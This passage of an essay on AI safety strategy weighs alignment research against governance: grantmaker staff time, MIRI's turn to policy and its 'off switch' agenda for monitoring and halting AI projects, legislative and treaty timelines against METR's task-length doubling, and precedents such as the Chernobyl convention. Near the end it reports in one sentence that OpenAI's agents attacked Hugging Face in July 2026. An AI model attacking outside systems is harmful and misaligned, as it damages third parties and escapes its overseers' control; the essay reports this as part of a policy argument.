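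Coefficient Giving has 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams, by Manifund's count, so $1 billion a year works out at about $23 million each. When one of them spends an hour on a proposal for alignment research, they have an hour less to look for someone to build a power meter for treaty inspectors. Research and governance therefore compete for staff time, even though the money could pay for both.

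The three also compete for engineers. Someone who can find hidden training in a data centre's power readings could probably do useful work on interpretability. Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals listed software engineering and information security among the relevant skills. A diplomat can't switch to interpretability so easily. In September the American and Chinese officials discussed AI during regular trade negotiations, so an AI agreement probably competes for their time with tariffs far more than with alignment research.

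Computing power inside AI companies is similar. A company can move it from customers or capability research to safety research, but can't use it to get a treaty ratified. Even money is harder to move between the three than the table suggests. American law limits how much charities can lobby, so a donor who wants to pay for a campaign in Congress may have to give through a different kind of organisation and lose a tax deduction. Governance groups may also refuse money connected with the companies they want to regulate. Astralis takes none from major AI companies or their employees, whereas an alignment researcher might accept it.

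### The organisation that chose

MIRI is the best-known example of an organisation that moved from research to governance. It began in 2000 with the aim of building superhuman AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was wrong, and alignment became MIRI's main concern. Its last big research programme started in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

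MIRI (2024) announced in January that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research. It said it had become more pessimistic about anybody solving alignment in time, and that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. For example, its chief executive had attended a Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than anything else.

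In 2025 its governance team published a research agenda that considers four possible futures. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development, and eventually use it. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control everyone else's. In the third, governments leave companies largely alone. In the fourth, rival countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The team wants the off switch because it considers the second and third futures far too dangerous and isn't sure that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable.

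MIRI argues that an off switch, meaning the ability to monitor and stop AI projects, would be worth having even for people who doubt that misaligned AI is a serious danger, because it would also help against terrorism. Much of the work this requires is technical. For example, MIRI wants to know what engineers could do now towards tamper-proof monitoring of chips, and what law would require it. So an organisation that gives up alignment research for governance can still need technical researchers.

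MIRI also had trouble raising money for its new direction. It sought $6 million at the end of 2025, including $1.6 million of matching funds. It secured the matching money but announced a total of just over $1.8 million from its supporters. It had warned that it didn't know how many of its earlier donors would support governance and communication. Donations may also have seemed less urgent because MIRI expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserve. Still, the result suggests that people who fund AI safety in general won't necessarily fund a campaign to stop superintelligence.

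Some of the criticism came from inside MIRI. In a footnote to its 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was still what MIRI could do best. She wanted more of that research to support regulation, for instance by working out how to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. Under her proposal, MIRI could keep doing research while supporting regulation, because the same research would serve both companies and regulators.

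A commenter thought MIRI had given up on alignment too early, and estimated that only 10 or 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it, so a field can look hopeless shortly before someone makes progress. This is a good argument for funding a few unusual researchers, but not for expecting them to succeed by any particular date, and timing was MIRI's main worry.

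Another commenter worried that MIRI would lose credibility if it told everyone that alignment is extremely hard and researchers then appeared to make progress. People might stop listening to its other warnings, even if the progress wasn't real. Someone defending MIRI in reply accepted that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected a solution in time. On this view, progress on alignment would weaken the case for the campaign. An organisation that also did research would be better able to tell people whether the progress was real.

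The philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly for doing everything. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says society is better off with more options and calls his position a "kitchen sink approach". The post accuses him of wanting humanity to put all its eggs in one basket by building superintelligence and hoping for the best. He thinks putting all the eggs in one basket describes MIRI's position better than his own.

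MacAskill is right about the world as a whole, but MIRI is still small enough to specialise, like the small donors discussed earlier. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, a little over 1% of what the funders in the table gave.

### Laws take years and models take months

A shortage of time is harder to fix than a shortage of money. The table below shows how long a few instruments took, or will take, to become binding.

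| Instrument | Start | Effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Act proposed, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, AI in products such as medical devices | Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
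| Council of Europe convention | Negotiators first met, April 2022 | April 2027 at the earliest | 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Formal working group, 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years |

The EU's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law postponed them to the dates in the table (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). This was partly because the technical standards were late, so a shortage of technical work held up the regulation. California was quicker partly because its legislators could build on a stricter bill they had worked on in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

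METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR found that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

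Other estimates are a little slower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, as does the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, its index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress may be fast but not accelerating.

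If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year. The EU postponed its first set of high-risk duties by 16 months, which is enough time for a sixteenfold increase. Over five years the increase would be more than 30,000-fold, which is a good reason to doubt that the trend will last that long. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. But a legislator who starts work on a detailed law today can't know much about the models it will apply to.

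### What could be ready, and when

Suppose work on several measures started in December 2026 and each took about as long as its nearest precedent. The dates for chips are based on the estimates Ansari cites.

| Date | What could be ready |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | New research grants, rewards for whistleblowers, attempts to fool existing monitoring devices |
| Mid-2027 | A treaty requiring countries to report serious AI incidents, if they moved as fast as after Chernobyl |
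| Start of 2028 | Another law like California's |
| Mid-2028 to end of 2030 | Designs for chips with secure counters |
| 2031 | A law as slow as the EU's rules for general-purpose models, or a treaty as slow as the Council of Europe's |
| Mid-2032 to end of 2034 | Secure counters in most advanced chips |

The table includes only the first grants for alignment research, because nobody knows when the research will succeed. It can still produce useful tests and partial methods in the meantime.

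Measures that take effect at different times can protect people from different dangers. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% before 2032 and, if the world survives until then, 40% afterwards. A quick law halves the first risk and a slow treaty halves the second. With neither, the chance of surviving both periods is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. The treaty alone raises this to 64%, a gain of 16 percentage points. If the law is also in place, the treaty raises it from 54% to 72%, a gain of 18. The law makes the treaty slightly more valuable because the world is more likely to survive until the treaty takes effect.

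The quick measures can also be steps towards the slow ones. Whistleblower schemes and power meters could make a first, limited agreement possible, and secure chips could later replace some of these measures. Engineers don't have to wait for negotiations to finish before working on the chips, and they shouldn't, because the chips could take longer than the negotiations.

This doesn't remove the competition for people in 2027. If the same ten engineers could work on either tests for next year's models or counters for the chips of 2032, somebody has to decide which they do. Slow measures have to start early, when urgent work also needs doing.

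### Should we do whatever is fastest?

People who expect very powerful AI soon often conclude that slow measures are a waste of effort. If there is a 50% chance that the danger arrives before 2032, a treaty that takes effect in 2032 must be twice as effective as a measure available now to be as valuable. If the chance is 80%, it must be five times as effective. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. This seems a sensible way to handle the uncertainty.

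Research, regulation and treaties all include quick projects and slow ones. A government can require companies to report incidents much sooner than it can set up a licensing agency. Researchers can improve the monitoring of today's models within months, while a theory of how to align superintelligence might take decades. So short timelines are a reason to favour the quicker projects in each field, but not obviously a reason to favour one field over the others. The quickest measure is usually a voluntary promise, which may be too weak to help and could reduce support for something better.

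Treaties can also be agreed much faster than the table of precedents suggests. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it took effect a month later. The negotiators had a head start because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before.

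The nuclear test ban of 1963 is an even better example. After nearly five years of talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the final text in Moscow in ten days that July, and the treaty was in force by October. The Americans and British had already presented a draft of a similar partial ban in 1962, and the 1963 treaty needed no inspectors.

These cases support MIRI's plan to have what it calls "shovel-ready packages" for politicians who suddenly want them. A draft costs little, and writing it early leaves time to find the mistakes. But both agreements were easy in important respects. The Chernobyl convention only required countries to share information, and the test ban left out underground tests. Leaders can sign a treaty sooner in a crisis, but chip factories still can't produce secure counters that nobody has designed. An emergency treaty on AI would therefore have to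 rely on whatever verification tools existed at the time.

MIRI's draft agreement had been public since 2025 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By the end of September there was a voluntary accord and a US-Chinese dialogue, but no binding limit on AI development. Trump didn't want one, so a better draft would hardly have helped. A worse incident might persuade him or his successor to accept a limit, and negotiators would then need inspectors and equipment as well as a draft.
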